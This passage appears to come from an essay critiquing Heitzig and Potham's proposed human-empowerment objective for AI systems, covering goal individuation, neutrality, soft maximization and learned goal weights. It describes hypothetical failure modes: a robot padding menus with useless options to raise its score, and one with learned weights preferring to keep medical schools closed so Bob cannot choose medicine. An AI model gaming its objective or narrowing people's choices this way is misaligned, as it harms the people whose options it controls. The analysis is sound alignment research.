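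Whether near-duplicates count as extra options depends on how someone lists the goals. A second clinic without surgeons adds no achievable goals if "having the operation" is a single goal, but it adds one if each building is a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the metric could be distorted when some goals are "individuated in much more variations than others". They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But the designer of the world model then decides whether two doors lead to the same state or to different states.

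### Reasons for treating all goals alike

Heitzig and Potham deliberately make the robot neutral among people's goals because, they argue, those goals change, we can't reliably infer them from behavior, and any prediction of them is uncertain. A robot that considers all possible goals doesn't need data about any individual and can't act on a mistaken belief about what that person wants. Objectives based on human values or a list of basic capabilities would require the robot to understand what things mean to people, and such lists are hard to compile. Heitzig and Potham prefer to rely on facts about which actions lead to which states.

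The grid experiments with trapped people give this argument some support, since goal inference failed badly when the list of candidate goals was wrong. They also show a drawback, since inference was faster when the list was short and correct. The argument is strongest for goals that a person might have. Uncertainty about whether a patient will prefer the county or the east hospital is a good reason to keep both available, but it is a weaker reason to count a clinic without surgeons as a choice, because we can be fairly sure that a patient who needs an operation won't want to go there. Their axioms nevertheless require every possible state to belong to at least one goal.

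Heitzig and Potham propose *soft maximization*, in which the robot chooses actions at random but favors those that score higher on the metric. An action that scores 1 bit more than another is 2^b times as likely to be chosen, where b sets how strongly the robot maximizes. They advise against full maximization because the robot's model of the world may be wrong, and because the metric almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which full maximization could drive to undesirable extremes. But if b is too low, the robot will too often take actions that the metric correctly identifies as disempowering.

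Softness helps when padding raises the score only a little. If there is one patient and the robot looks only at that patient's present power, with b = 1 and the other settings at 1, the robot is only 1.4% more likely to choose the six clinics than the five hospitals. But it is about 38 times as likely to choose the ten small questions as the five hospitals, because the questions score more than 5 bits higher. A lower b would reduce that ratio, but it would also make the robot less likely to choose real improvements.

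Heitzig and Potham suggest that future work could let the robot learn which goals people have and weight each goal in the sum by how likely it currently considers that goal. This would give up neutrality but could prevent the padding in our example. Suppose the robot puts the chance that a patient wants each of two good hospitals at 45%, and each of five clinics at 2%. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the weighted sum is 0.70 for a menu of the two hospitals and 0.30 for a menu of all seven places, so the robot would leave the clinics out. If people made no mistakes, the sum would be the probability that the menu contains what the person wants. Arrow's formula gives the same probability when utility is 1 for getting the desired option and 0 for anything else.

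But learned weights bring back the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose that after the government bans medical schools, the robot concludes that there is a 90% chance that Bob wants to farm and a 10% chance that he wants to be a doctor. The weighted sum is 0.78 if both careers are open and 0.90 if only farming is. The robot would therefore have a reason to keep the schools closed, because Bob might choose medicine by mistake if it were available.

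Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how quickly the robot learns and unlearns goals. A robot that soon forgot what it had learned about Bob would give medicine more weight again, but it would also go back to crediting the clinics.
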